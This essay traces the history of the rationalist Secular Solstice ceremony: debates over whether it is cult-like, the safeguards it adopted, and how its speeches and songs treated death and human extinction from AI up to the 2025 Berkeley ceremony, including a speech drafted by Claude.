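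Commenters also debated whether the group actually was a cult. One argued that people who openly worry about being in a cult probably aren't in one. Another replied that the followers of Ayn Rand, the novelist and champion of individualism, had jokingly called their circle "The Collective". Rand's circle later became notorious for expelling dissenters, so joking about the danger is evidently not much protection.

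How a group treats its members is a more useful sign of a harmful cult than whether it holds rituals. Harmful cults typically demand large amounts of money, cut people off from their families and punish disagreement. Solstice happens once a year, costs little and has no central authority. In 2012, Arnold asked people who found it weird to say so, even if only to be counted. A church service is a fairer comparison, because Solstice has communal singing, moral reflection and favourite texts, many of them by one man. But churches differ enormously in how they treat doubt, so we can't infer much from the resemblance. Arnold was more worried about the ordinary ways in which organisations become narrow-minded, which are harder to notice than a ritual. A rationalist group's behaviour during the rest of the year is better evidence of whether it is healthy than its Solstice is.

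The organisers did respond to the problem of appearances. In *Solstice Evolutionary Paths*, Arnold (2017) recalls spending four years making the New York ceremony more acceptable to the public and no more cult-like than it needed to be. He dropped the Lovecraft material early on, although by 2017 he was keen to help people run small ceremonies of cosmic horror for 20 to 50 guests. Cutting Lovecraft probably made Solstice look more normal, but it can't have done much to protect anyone's beliefs, because no guest was going to start believing in Lovecraft's fictional god Cthulhu. The organisers kept the readings from the Sequences, which guests might well believe.

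### Does every group need one?

Some critics objected to hearing that every LessWrong group should want a ritual, though they didn't mind New Yorkers enjoying one. One of them compared it to joining a golf club whose other members all happen to bowl, which is fine until they spend the whole day talking about bowling. The New York group was especially influential, so other groups might copy it, and a person who wanted to discuss AI and philosophy could end up with no other group to join.

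A defender replied that a group could play the board game Catan every week without turning into a Catan club, so one ritual a year was unlikely to take over. This seems true, but the critics also objected to how supporters talked. Supporters had written that humans need ritual, when they knew only that *some* humans like it. One supporter cited research showing that churchgoers are happier than other people. Even if going to church causes the happiness, an average is weak evidence about someone who hates singing in groups. The critics were right about this, and supporters could have agreed without giving anything up, since a voluntary party doesn't need to satisfy a universal human need.

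They also argued about recruitment. Arnold said he would be most alarmed if the community began to seek new members for their money or just to increase its numbers. Another commenter thought this was already happening. Arnold answered that there were good reasons to want more people, such as having enough in one city to form a group or hearing a wider range of opinions. He accepted that "get more members" was a crude goal, and that a community pursuing it could easily forget why it wanted them. The 800-seat concert he planned in 2013 was at least close to the kind of recruitment he found alarming, because he wanted to attract strangers partly out of concern about existential risk.

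### Safeguards for the participants

In 2011 one commenter proposed five rules, all based on things that had gone wrong in other communities. The most useful gave everyone the right to stay silent or depart from the script, without explanation, rather than say something they thought was false. If people did this often, the organisers should change the script. The other rules told people to keep revising beliefs they had affirmed, tolerate no abuse of power, make alcohol and other drugs easy to refuse, and put reality before symbolism, so that a guest who is allergic to the symbolic food, for example, doesn't eat it.

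A reader worried that organisers would treat such a list as complete and accept harmful practices it didn't mention. The reader suggested a moderator who would look for signs of trouble without telling the designers what was on the list. This might catch problems that no rule covered, but the designers would have to trust the moderator a great deal.

The right to silence is easier to adopt, and people already use it. One guest in 2012 didn't sing along with everything and felt perfectly comfortable. But silence only helps people who have noticed that they disagree. Other guests also can't tell who is silent, especially in a dark hall with hundreds of people, so a guest with doubts may still think everyone else is certain.

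Litanies were another early safeguard. The Litany of Tarski doesn't commit anyone to a particular doctrine, so no discovery can make it obsolete. But in his 2011 essay, Arnold warned that the words are useless unless people seriously consider both possibilities. A year later he suspected that reciting it in a group didn't do much good, although it was harmless and fun. The choice of examples can also influence people. One litany in the 2012 programme concerned the possibility that simulated minds would outcompete everyone in a "race to the bottom". People could recite it without believing this would happen, but doing so probably made it seem more worth worrying about than the many disasters the organisers hadn't chosen.

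### Telling people what the ritual is for

Another safeguard is to tell the audience what the organisers are trying to do. In *What Exactly Are We Doing Here?*, Taymon Beal opened a ceremony in the holiday's fifth year by asking why secular humanists had gathered in a religious building to do something that sounded suspiciously like a religious service. Beal suggested that religion may have helped early tribes cooperate. Shared rituals and stories would have made people trust one another, and that trust might have made their tribes more likely to survive. Beal admitted to not being an anthropologist and not knowing how many experts would agree.

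Beal also used Stonehenge as an example, but drew a different moral from Arnold's. On one theory, people built it as a place of healing, where they struck the stones to make ringing sounds that were meant to cure the sick. If so, they cooperated for centuries on a treatment that didn't work. Beal asked if people could now have the benefits of ritual without the false beliefs, and called Solstice "a test of that hypothesis". To show how, Beal told the audience directly that the evening's theme was cooperation and that any gods they heard about were metaphors.

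This openness makes it easier for people to decide whether to take part, and rules out the worst sort of manipulation. It probably doesn't stop the songs from affecting them, since people who know how a film composer makes an audience cry still cry. Telling people the purpose of an evening also doesn't test its assumptions. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, Heninger complained that speakers had made people more worried about AI by treating the danger as common knowledge instead of arguing for it.

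Solstice also isn't much of a test in the scientific sense. Beal didn't name any result that would count as failure. Guests who enjoy themselves and come back show that a secular ritual can be popular, but someone would have to compare their beliefs with those of similar people who stayed at home to find out whether the ritual distorts them.

### Feedback and change

Arnold gave the New York mailing list an anonymous feedback box in 2011 and received several criticisms that nobody had posted in public. A commenter recommended sending an anonymous survey to everyone who had attended, because people who have put time into something will look for reasons to think it was worthwhile, and may not want to hurt the organiser's feelings. Anonymous feedback is an easy and effective way to find out what upset people, but they can't report a bias they haven't noticed in themselves.

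Arnold also made it the first rule of his ritual book that organisers must re-evaluate every part of the ceremony each year and change at least one part that nobody had changed before. He hadn't settled the wording, but the rule was meant to stop anything from becoming too sacred to give up. The commenter who wanted to use ritual for settled truths objected that ritual works by repetition, so constant change would defeat its purpose.

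By 2017, one participant felt that the organisers had neglected the idea. The ceremony relied on speeches unchanged from the previous year, and the participant asked whether the community had learned anything new. In the participant's ideal Solstice, organisers would tell people in advance how each part was meant to affect them, occasionally give up the best-loved part, and allow five minutes for everyone to consider whether to go ahead. Objectors would have a place to stand and be counted, and some people in the audience would dissent on purpose. The participant was thinking of the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer, but did so much less often if even one other person gave the right one.

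Arnold liked planned dissent but thought it would be very hard to do. If organisers kept only what everyone agreed with, the evening would be bland, and if people argued during it, the argument would take over. He preferred to let people signal disagreement silently and discuss it afterwards in a special place. This seems workable, and it would partly fix the weakness of private silence, because others could see the disagreement.

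He was less willing to change the programme every year, because people need to know a song for a long time before it becomes sacred to them, and writing new ones is exhausting. He had written "Endless Lights" so that organisers could one day leave out "Brighter Than Today" and practise letting go, perhaps every five to seven years. Two years later, the Berkeley organisers put both songs in the same programme. Their choice is understandable, since a ceremony becomes powerful partly because people can't bear to lose its favourite songs. But the rule about change was meant to prevent that attachment.

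### The 2018 advice

Since 2012, Arnold had put a warning at the front of the book of songs and speeches he compiled for Solstice. On 5 December 2018 he published a version of the warning on LessWrong so people could read it before they came. He still thought ritual was less dangerous to clear thinking than the everyday influence of friends, but he asked guests and organisers to take more care.

Arnold thought guests should consider beforehand, in daylight, whether the ideas behind the ceremony seemed true and good enough to reinforce with "emotional tricks". Those who weren't sure should at least be able to trust that the experience would be good for them. To help them, he listed the main assumptions: that evidence and reasoning are the best way to understand the world, that the world is indifferent to human suffering, that people are right to want to change it, and that each person could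 help, though some may need to sort out their own lives first. He also listed more specific claims, such as that death is bad, that civilisation could be destroyed, and that AI will probably transform the future one way or another.

Arnold's list looks rather like a creed, but he wanted people to examine it alone and decide whether to come, whereas worshippers usually recite a creed together during the service. This is the best of the safeguards, because people judge the list before the music starts. But it only works if they read it, and someone who comes with a friend to a large public Solstice may never have heard of it.

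Organisers should review the assumptions and the programme every year. Arnold advised them to make songs and stories vaguer where the underlying claims are more specific, and to be ready to discard any factual claim, however pretty the lyric. The advice is sound, because a song about wanting to know the truth will still be fine if AI turns out to be harmless, but one that gives a date may embarrass everyone. Following it, though, brings back the problem he left open in 2011, when he found general cheers for science too weak to answer the fear of death and extinction. Organisers haven't always been cautious, as the song about taking the sun apart within twenty years shows. When Arnold directed the 2025 Berkeley ceremony, he made it a rule not to press a particular p(doom) on the audience.

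## How did the ceremony treat human extinction before 2025?

Arnold was worried about AI before he held the first Solstice. In his account of that night, posted under the name Raemon, he warned that anyone who built a thinking machine without first working out what people value could "really, really, wreck the world". He thought the damage would be worse than anything nature could do, and harder to reverse. He imagined an AI improving itself into something like a god, with barely any warning, while everyone else planned for slightly smaller iPhones. At the ceremony, he approached these fears indirectly.

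### Monsters and a cheerful song

Lovecraft's monsters were mostly there for fun. Arnold wrote that they did not directly parallel AI or existential risk, but "pay tribute to the core ideas" behind the group's concern with them. The main idea was indifference. Arnold thought that most minds that could be built would care no more about people than Lovecraft's gods do, and that making one that did care would be very hard.

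The comparison is fair, because the usual argument about AI involves a machine with the wrong goals and no malice. But it was a faint warning, since a guest who didn't already know that argument would have heard only a Christmas carol about fish men.

The guests came closer to the subject when they recited the Litany of Tarski about ever darker possibilities and when they sang "Singularity", a song about a transformed future. One of the anonymous comments Arnold received afterwards was about that song, and he was still reconsidering it when he published *Designing Ritual* a month later. The song stayed in use, and in 2019 it was one of the best-liked at the Berkeley ceremony.

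### The speech in the dark

The 2012 ceremony treated the end of the world as a joke but took death seriously. It opened with boisterous comic songs about the apocalypse. After several hours of singing and reading, someone put out the last candle, and Arnold told the audience about his grandmother.

She had been a dietitian who helped with research on diabetes. In her last years she lost her mobility, then her memory, and eventually almost all her speech, until Arnold no longer thought of her as a person. One day in hospital he sat holding her hand, got bored after ten minutes and told her he was going to find his mother. She squeezed his hand and said, "No, stay." He was humiliated to realise that she was still there and wanted company.

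Her funeral was a Catholic Mass. Arnold was grateful to say the Lord's Prayer in unison with a hundred people who didn't have to think about the words, but frustrated that he didn't believe what he was saying. Grieving people have no energy for anything new, so he wanted his own community to have words that were just as familiar and also true. In the autumn before the ceremony, one friend after another lost somebody, and Hurricane Sandy blacked out much of New York. He told the audience that he had set out to create a holiday about death, and that it had turned out to be a lot of responsibility.

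He asked people to face the fact that those they love will die, that nothing in the universe will step in, and that they have only each other. He found hope in the same story. Doctors had treated his grandmother's first cancer with chemotherapy, so she lived into her late eighties, and ploughs had cleared the snow so that two dozen relatives could reach her house at Christmas. He ended by praising the people in the room, including those who just made art or pies. He mentioned human extinction once, in a list of causes that guests were working on, alongside medicine, criminal justice and global poverty.

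For several years Arnold wrote a new speech for this moment about whatever he was grieving, and in *The Meditation on Winter* he calls it essentially the keynote of the event. The speech gave the holiday a serious centre, but it was designed for mourning individual people. In the 2012 speech, the family still gathers and researchers keep looking for better treatments. Every consolation it offers depends on someone surviving, so none applies to a disaster that kills everyone.

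The songs and readings at the 2012 Solstice made one guest feel, for the first time, that a terrible future might be likely whatever they personally did. The guest then wondered whether the chance of disaster despite everyone's best efforts was too demoralising to consider, even at Solstice.

### "In the vast majority of timelines, we lose"

Speakers in the Bay Area took up the subject more directly. In *Reflections* (2015), a speech for that year's ceremony, Nate Soares began with people who look at humanity, see war and suffering, and doubt that civilisation is worth defending. Whether it is worth defending comes before any question about probabilities, since extinction is a tragedy only if people are worth saving.

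The 2016 speech "Invincible Summer" went much further. Its author, who writes the blog *Agenty Duck*, has seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. The speech describes a day when the author lay on a basement floor for hours, feeling as if at the bottom of a deep well, and came very close to dying. The author saw stars through miles of imagined water, and in each star a possible future self. One was teaching logic to first-year students, one learning to paint, and one laughing in the summer sun. The author decided to live in order to protect those possibilities.

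The author then described humanity as being in the same well, with nobody to reach down and help. In the author's view, no law of nature guarantees that things will turn out all right, and "in the vast majority of timelines, we lose". The author suggested holding on to a vivid picture of what winning would be like, because such pictures give people a reason to fight even if they aren't predictions.

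A speaker told a public Solstice that humanity would probably fail. This was six years before Arnold began to worry about whether the ceremony could bear such a message. *Sentiment Shaping and Tuning* (2016) reports that the speech drew more intensely positive feedback than anything else the author had made.

The same post explains how the author wrote the speech, which is a reason for some caution about the line on losing. The author divided a draft into pieces by emotion and listed the emotions, a little over thirty, without the content. The author then rearranged the list until it fell and rose twice, with the second fall deeper, and put the text in that order. The line about losing comes near the bottom of the second fall, where the plan called for despair, and the speech gives no argument for it. The author may well have had good grounds for believing it, but the audience could not tell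 whether it was a considered estimate or was included for its emotional effect.

The next year's organisers dropped the speech, according to *Bay Solstice 2017*. Another participant that winter thought the Bay Area ceremony had been moving from existential risk towards community.

### A bomb across the bay

Arnold moved to Berkeley in 2017 and returned to New York that December to give the speech for the Moment of Darkness. The theme of the evening was knowledge passed between generations. In *Eternal Winter, Endless Light* (Arnold, 2017), he says this takes mentors, children willing to challenge them, and a future for the children to live in.

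He had begun to doubt the last of these soon after the move. North Korea was testing nuclear weapons, and seismologists had evidence of warheads of more than 100 kilotons. Its missiles could reach the west coast of the United States, where San Francisco was a plausible target. A friend worked out the blast radius and estimated that people in Berkeley would probably survive if they stayed indoors. (This seems right for a bomb of about that size, since Berkeley is about ten miles from the centre of San Francisco.) Arnold did not find the estimate very reassuring. He told the audience that he had no idea how frightened he ought to be, because journalists and politicians have reasons to exaggerate. But that year, for the first time, he felt in his gut that there were no competent grown-ups somewhere making sure things would be okay.

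He then turned to what all the stars were for, a question people often asked him after Solstice. The first half of a ceremony deals with real history and real problems. The second half leaves the problems unsolved and has everyone sing about space, which some guests had called science fiction or wish fulfilment. Arnold thought the criticism was fair. He answered that nobody knows the solutions yet, that the people in the room disagreed about what a good future would be, and that he wouldn't want to enshrine his best guesses in a song.

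What he could offer was a very long view. The sun will die in about five billion years, and he saw only three possibilities for what would have happened by then. Humanity's descendants might have died out long before. People might have created systems too powerful to control, which would spread across the universe without caring about anything we value. Or humanity might have grown up, in which case the death of the sun would be a fairly simple problem. (Astronomers would give a tighter deadline, since the sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years.)

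Two of the three endings are catastrophes, including the AI disaster that rationalists fear most, so Arnold was hardly hiding the risk. But the speech kept the immediate danger separate from extinction. The bomb was close and concrete but would not have destroyed even Berkeley, let alone humanity, while extinction was somewhere in the next five billion years. The speech presented the bomb in what rationalists call near mode, as real and close at hand rather than distant and abstract. Before 2022, Solstice attendees were rarely asked to think about extinction that way.

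Readers disagreed about how to respond to the speech. One, who had grown up late in the Cold War, pointed out that the Doomsday Clock has always stood at minutes to midnight. This reader was not comforted, but thought small improvements were a better use of effort than the big question. Another was struggling with the news about North Korea and couldn't tell whether they were overreacting when frightened or underreacting when calm, a problem that also applies to AI.

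### Arnold changes his mind

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Arnold's estimate of the danger had already been rising for some time, and in an essay that December he wrote that AI was pretty likely to kill everyone this century. In *Future Proofing Solstice* (Arnold, 2025), he writes that the future had seemed "comfortably 'over there'" when he started in 2011, but was now already happening. Since 2022 he had worried that Solstice wasn't set up for people to look at extinction as something concrete and close in a psychologically healthy way. He had tried to build this in at the beginning, but once he put the chance of doom above 50 per cent, he felt that the ceremony wasn't helping as he had wanted.

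The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 50 per cent, because a one-in-five chance of everyone dying would also be dreadful. But the figure does change what a hopeful ending means. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 per cent can treat the darkness as a warning and the returning light as the likely outcome, while someone above 50 per cent thinks the outcome represented by the darkness is more likely.

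Other organisers also noticed a change. The speaker in *Solstice Then And Now* says that each year since ChatGPT's release, it has looked more like the world might end soon, and that the programme now has more pieces about finding meaning in limited time and being grateful for what one has. The speaker adds that Solstice should never glorify extinction, and that people should do everything they can to prevent it.

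### Three winters in the Bay Area

Scott Alexander's ceremony took place at the Chabot Space and Science Center in Oakland on 17 December 2022 (*Bay 2022 Solstice*, 2022), less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out. It opened with a comic speech about the end of the world, *Introduction (Bay 2022)*. The speaker says that winter has been threatening people with "sham apocalypses" for five thousand years. In the speaker's telling, plants die, animals vanish and leaves turn the colour of blood, and then the sun comes back and it was all a prank.

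The speaker said the pranks had lately become less funny, citing a new wave of the pandemic and a war involving a nuclear power. The speaker also alluded to a bad autumn, probably meaning the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised large sums for work on existential risk. At the first Solstice, Arnold had asked whether the world would last another five thousand years, and now some people wondered whether it would last another twelve. The speaker consoled the audience by saying that they had got through the darkest night of 2022 and that, whatever else might kill them, that night would not.

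The joke is good and honest because the speaker promises almost nothing. A record of survived winters is weak evidence about the future, since any audience able to hear the speech must have survived all of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also wrote a piece for the programme some months before the model's public release. Arnold later implied that the piece was bad.

Tchetchetkine joked about the overcrowding a year later. One person who watched the livestream found the ceremony very moving and a useful call to action.

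Tchetchetkine made human extinction central to the ceremony in 2023. Her *Bay Winter Solstice call for speech pitches* listed mortality, human frailty and existential risk among the likely themes, along with "being okay in a world that isn't". At the ceremony, she told the audience that they had come to sit in the darkness, grieve it and find their way through it.

Jeffrey Heninger's *My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice* describes an evening in six parts, named Bonfire, Embers, Night, Dawn, Morning and Tomorrows. A speaker in Embers mentioned existential risk together with mortality and brokenness, and someone offered people the chance to step out before the lights went down. Heninger thought the offer meant less than it seemed to, because walking out of such an event takes a lot of courage.

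The therapist with the nursery rhyme, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the main speech of the Night. She said that AI might end humanity and all good things with it, and might kill her own children. She described the risk as mostly beyond individuals' control and said that grieving properly takes work. After a pause for breath, she pointed out that she and her children still existed. She said it was too early to give up, but that people were allowed to work on something else, look after their own small corner of the world and enjoy themselves. The song "No One Survives" followed.

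Human extinction came up again after "Brighter Than Today", when most ceremonies have left the subject behind. In "I Have Seen the Tops of Clouds", Daniel Speyer recalls that Lord Kelvin said steel could never fly, and hopes for "similar errors in proofs we'll all die". Heninger remembered this as the gloomiest line of the night. Tchetchetkine, who had written new music for the words, did not believe any such proof existed. Kelvin hadn't proved his claim about steel either. He had only said that he had no faith in any flight except ballooning, so the comparison is more encouraging than the song makes it sound.

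Heninger criticised this talk, among others, for presenting the danger from AI without arguing for it. He also doubted that someone who admitted she hadn't worked out how to live with this fear should be advising several hundred people about it, and he thought the net effect was depressing. Tchetchetkine answered that nobody has fully solved grief and fear, and that people can only share the bits of wisdom they have. That seems right about grief, but it doesn't answer Heninger's first criticism, because a speech about coping with a danger takes the danger for granted, however modest the speaker is.

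Other people made the opposite complaint, that the 2023 ceremony hadn't been dark enough, as Arnold recalls in *Follow through on Bay Solstice*. This confused him, because he thought it was the darkest large Bay Area ceremony since 2019. He explained that they didn't see the darkness because it took a different form from the one they expected. Someone who came to confront the prospect of dying may not find a talk about how to keep living dark. Some of the guests most worried about AI also felt that the evening wasn't for them, although it was explicitly about whether humanity would survive.

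Guests who hoped to help save the world felt left out again in 2024, with better reason, and told Arnold they were sad about it. Ozy Brennan's ceremony, held in Berkeley on 20 December, was about ordinary daily life. In *Bay Winter Solstice 2024* (2024), Brennan asked for people to read original pieces on the malaria vaccine and the abolition of slavery. In both cases, people greatly reduced an old evil, and neither topic requires the audience to have an opinion about AI. Arnold also hopes to help save the world, but thought Brennan had acknowledged what he cared about. The person who had watched the 2022 livestream attended this ceremony and left feeling defiant and ready to do their part.

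These complaints come from a handful of people, and most are reported from Arnold's memory. They don't suggest that any one level of darkness would have satisfied everyone. In 2023, one guest found the programme too gloomy, while others found the same programme not dark enough.

### Can the answer be no?

By the end of 2025 Arnold thought an organiser had two honest choices. One was to admit to the audience that the ceremony would avoid looking closely at whether humanity would survive, because he knew of no healthy way for a crowd of that size to ask the question if the answer was probably no. The other was to work out how to ask it well. He based this on a LessWrong saying, "Yes Requires the Possibility of No". If a doctor tells every patient that they are healthy, the diagnosis tells you nothing. Likewise, a ceremony that would end in hope whatever people believed about their chances can't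 give anyone a reason to be hopeful.

In 2016, 2017 and 2023, speakers told the Solstice audience that humanity might not survive, but each time the order of the evening implied that it would. One could object that Solstice isn't a forecast. People sing to get their courage up, and "Brighter Than Today" says only that tomorrow *can* be brighter, which is true unless doom is certain. This is a good defence of the lyric but a weaker one of the evening's arc, in which the lights come back every year. The arc's confidence is based on the sun's return, which is certain in a way that humanity's survival is not.

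A ceremony that allowed the answer "no" might need the option of ending in the dark. Arnold raised this possibility in his December 2022 essay, and two readers were willing to consider it. One thought it would suit the last Solstice before the end of the world, and compared it to the final episode of the sitcom *Dinosaurs*, in which the family huddles together as an ice age begins. The other insisted on a clear warning beforehand, because getting invested in a Solstice that never lifted their spirits again would distress them and probably do more harm than good.

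It's also unclear what a healthy response to probable extinction would be. One commenter on *Future Proofing Solstice* doubted that there is one, arguing that no way of having a car crash is good for the body, and that believing the world is about to end may injure the mind just as surely. Another replied that people in encircled armies and besieged cities still had better and worse ways to behave. Arnold presumably wanted the best available way, even if it hurt. The first commenter basically agreed, but still didn't think "healthy" was the right word.

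A third reader suggested learning from the botanists at the Leningrad seed bank, who protected their collection during the German siege in the Second World War while some of them starved. They thought of honour and of the generations who would need the seeds. But the reader pointed out that the botanists had a job to do, and it is much harder to know what to tell people who can do nothing about the danger.

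## What happened when the 2025 Berkeley ceremony faced extinction by AI?

Arnold hosted the ceremony in Berkeley on 6 December 2025, after thinking about it for three years. In *Future Proofing Solstice*, posted five days earlier, he called the ceremony a capstone for the first half of his adult life and compared it to a television season finale. A reader replied that the show now seemed to be about how many more seasons it would get.

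Arnold went ahead partly because he thought the community needed to face the question. He had read the objection that there is no healthy way to believe the world is ending, and the reply that encircled armies and besieged cities found better and worse ways to carry on. The person who replied admitted having read only a little about sieges, and didn't know what the better ways were. Another weakness of the comparison is that everyone in a besieged city knows there is an enemy outside, whereas people in Arnold's audience disagreed about whether they were in serious danger.

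The objector also said that many people, at least in the United States, assume there must be a healthy state to aim for, and judge a response by whether it feels good or acceptable. If every honest response to extinction feels bad, people who judge this way will reject all of them, including the best one. So a guest leaving the theatre upset doesn't prove that the ceremony failed, though it hardly counts in the ceremony's favour.

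### What Arnold was trying to do

Arnold set out his aims in *Follow through on Bay Solstice*, which he wrote soon after the ceremony. He wanted people to face the possibility that AI would quite likely kill everyone soon, and to offer them several healthy ways to live with it. He hoped that anyone whom none of these suited would look for their own. He also wanted to celebrate life as fully as he could and to end with as much hope as he could muster. He therefore meant the evening to be darker than any previous large public Solstice, with a brighter light to balance it.

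Arnold described the dark part as a chance to "Pre-Grieve", and compared it to Stoic meditation. Ancient Stoics such as Seneca recommended imagining the loss of things you love, so that the loss would be less of a shock if it came. This normally prepares people for life after a loss, but nobody would be alive after extinction. Arnold hoped that vague fear would have less power over people in the meantime. This is a sensible aim for someone who already lives with that fear, but the exercise could easily frighten someone who hadn't been afraid before.

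He did not want to convert anyone. He guessed that fewer than a quarter of the audience shared his pessimism, which would be at most about 120 people in a full theatre. He expected another substantial group to be less pessimistic but unsure how to think about the question, and hoped they would think more clearly once they had dealt with their feelings about it. He acknowledged that Solstice has a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" and thought organisers shouldn't use it to shape people's beliefs.

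That rule is hard to keep. When the founder of a holiday tells people in a dark hall that humanity probably won't survive, they hear it from someone they respect, when nobody is going to argue. Arnold could at least make clear that he was speaking for himself, and one item in the programme was called "2022 (Or, 'Where Ray's Coming From')", after the year when his worry about Solstice began. But a sincere personal confession can be more persuasive than an argument. Arnold didn't report whether anyone's p(doom) had changed, so how well he kept his rule is unknown.

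To find problems in advance, he held three rehearsals, invited people he expected to find the central idea off-putting, and revised his wording each time. Half an hour before the ceremony, he was still working on a speech with someone who had felt a bit alienated at the dress rehearsal. This person told him afterwards that the final versions had met a wide range of people where they were, while still suggesting that this might be the last Solstice.

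This was probably his most useful precaution, because a survey afterwards can only help the next year's audience. But it was limited because people who agree to attend a rehearsal and criticise it are likely to be more patient than strangers who have bought tickets, and they know what is coming.

### The evening in order

The organisers hoped to start at half past seven. In the lobby they hurriedly handed out strings of battery-powered fairy lights, which some people draped over their shoulders. The strings gave each person a small light, as candles had in Oakland, that they could switch off and on again.

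According to RNS, Arnold and the band began by leading the audience in "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", followed by "Bring the Light". The first song suited an evening about doom, since the people who sing it in Monty Python's *Life of Brian* are being crucified. Arnold had chosen and ordered the songs to introduce each new difficulty gradually, so that people would learn to sing along mostly without noticing.

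Speeches came between the songs. In one, Arnold told the audience that Noël Regney and Gloria Shayne wrote the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?" as a plea for peace during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The story let people think about an earlier generation's fear of annihilation without having to agree about AI. The disaster that generation feared didn't happen. Later, another speaker described arranging for a friend who had died to be cryogenically preserved. The theatre's chandeliers dimmed a little with each sadder piece.

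Arnold then sat down on the edge of the stage in the dark. His voice broke as he whispered, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He told the audience that this could be the last Solstice.

In his 2012 speech he had mourned his grandmother, and in 2017 he had placed extinction sometime in the next five billion years. In 2025 he talked about the people in the room and the next few winters. A song called "The Last Lifeboat" followed the speech.

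The speech and the song were the turning point. The RNS reporter heard growing defiance, "if not quite hope", in the pieces that followed, which included "Not Resigned" and "Brighter Than Today". The house lights came up slowly, and people switched their fairy lights back on.

About two hours in, Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher who makes popular YouTube videos about the field, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb. Lewis argued that the bomb hadn't changed the human situation as much as people thought, because everyone was going to die anyway and earlier generations had lived with plague and raiders. If a bomb was coming, he wanted people to be doing ordinary human things when it came, such as working, teaching, listening to music and bathing the children. Miles's version replaced the bomb with AI and included singing, playing with children and calling one's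 elected representative among the worthwhile activities.

The consolations in Arnold's earlier speeches depended on somebody surviving, but this one doesn't, because a day spent teaching or singing is worth having even if few remain. Lewis's reasoning fits extinction less well. The reminder that you were going to die anyway may help with your own death, but not with the loss of everyone who would have lived later, which is much of what this audience fears. Lewis was also a Christian and didn't think death was the end. He wanted people to stop dwelling on something they couldn't control, but Miles changed that message by adding the telephone call, which gave his audience something to do about the threat.

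After Miles, several community members gave short speeches under the title "Living in a Possibly Doomed World". Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said that going insane because the world is ending "is a skill issue".

The ceremony ended with "Five Thousand Years", in which people leave the Earth and wave goodbye to a dying sun. The song assumes that humanity survives, which Arnold had doubted an hour or so earlier. By his own standard, a ceremony can offer honest hope only if it could also have accommodated the answer that humanity won't survive. The Lewis reading and the speeches on living with doom meet that standard, because they would be good advice in either case. The last song works only as a wish. Arnold had said that he wanted to finish with hope, but the lights would have come back up whatever he thought of humanity's chances.

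### Yudkowsky's advice

Arnold had asked Yudkowsky to explain how he copes, and Yudkowsky gives his longer answer in the essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He doubts that his three methods will help more than a few other people. The first comes from writing fiction. He finds it boring and predictable when a character goes mad because doom is approaching, and he refuses to be that character. The second is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. The third is simply to decide to stay sane.

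He knows that the third sounds useless, but he says some mental images feel like predictions and work as plans. On the rare occasions when he can't get out of bed, he pictures himself getting up in a few moments, lets the image take effect, and gets up. He thinks the same mechanism can do harm, because people who keep telling themselves that it would be natural to fall apart may be instructing themselves to do so.

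Yudkowsky treats the image as a plan he can change, keeps it separate from his estimate of what will happen, and insists that this isn't self-deception. The distinction is useful for Solstice because the Litany of Tarski is hard to apply to statements that come true partly because people believe them. It lets someone expect humanity to lose and still plan to behave well.

Video gamers use "skill issue" to taunt a player who blames the game for a loss. Yudkowsky's essay gives the phrase a kinder meaning, taken from his stories about followers of a god of self-improvement. They call something a skill issue to express the hope that it can be solved, without blaming anyone who hasn't solved it yet. He makes an exception for illness. If someone's brain is producing too little of some chemical, medication will probably work better than clear thinking.

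People in the theatre heard a much shorter version, and a guest who was barely coping could have taken it as a reproach. Arnold thought Yudkowsky had presented it well, as a general prompt rather than a recipe. He had wanted it in the programme because he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction, and it had helped to be told that he could just not do that.

One reader thought Yudkowsky had answered the easier question, since few people expect to run screaming through the streets. The harder problem is that the end of the world is so unlike anything people have prepared for that they can't tell what a sane response would be. Someone who found meaning in the hope of leaving a mark on the world may not know what to do when there will be no world left. Another person replied that staying still and dying quietly is already a better plan than going crazy, and that you can switch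 to a better one as soon as you think of it. This is true, but it sets a very low standard and doesn't help anyone find the better plan.

### Speeches that nobody gave

The short speeches were meant to show a wide range of ways to live with a high risk of extinction. In *Follow through on Bay Solstice*, Arnold writes that his greatest regret about the programme was that none of the speakers could represent people who don't work on the problem. He thinks not working on it is a legitimate choice, whether people make it because they don't know what would help or because they prefer to live in the moment.

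A few people considered speaking and decided against it because the mood of the event felt wrong to them. One might have told the audience that there isn't necessarily anything for them to do about existential risk, and that they don't need to have a task. Another had pursued big personal goals for years without success, eventually stopped having any, and was happier. A third wanted to point out that only humanity might be doomed, and that the world would go on without it. (An AI that used up the planet for its own purposes might not leave much of the world either, so this is less certain than it sounds.)

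The tone put off the people best able to reassure a guest who had no connection with AI safety. Their absence was a loss for a ceremony that was supposed to be worthwhile for everyone. At least one of them would have helped an audience of nearly 500, many of whom have ordinary jobs.

Arnold also cut a subplot about the future turning into the present. He had planned to include his 2012 song "Gonna be a Cyborg" because he liked how it had dated. He thought being a cyborg was as relevant as ever, but some of the details had changed.

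### Claude reads the script

The subplot would have ended with a contribution from Claude. Arnold intended to give Claude the entire script just before the ceremony and ask which themes were missing. Claude would then write a song about them and a speech to introduce the song. In his instructions, Arnold asked for world-class art that people would remember for decades.

Arnold ran a trial about three months beforehand. He avoided repeated attempts so that he wouldn't judge the idea by the best of them. Claude answered that the script had songs about catastrophe, grief and determination, but none about the daily work of trying, by which it meant the unglamorous work of solving problems with other people without knowing whether you will succeed. Arnold agreed that this was missing. He thought the song was not very good but had the right idea.

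He liked the speech better, although he had to shorten it, as he did with everyone's. In it, the narrator asks a friend, Sarah, how her work is going. Sarah does interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI system. She says her team got the model to light up in interesting ways but doesn't know what that means yet. So it's Tuesday, she supposes, and she laughs and goes back to work. The narrator reflects that frightened people want to jump to the end of the story, while most of life isn't lived at the climax. The speech ends with the line "Tomorrow's Wednesday."

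Arnold is very fond of the idea of Tuesdays, and wondered how Claude had known. He admitted he wouldn't have enjoyed the speech nearly as much otherwise.

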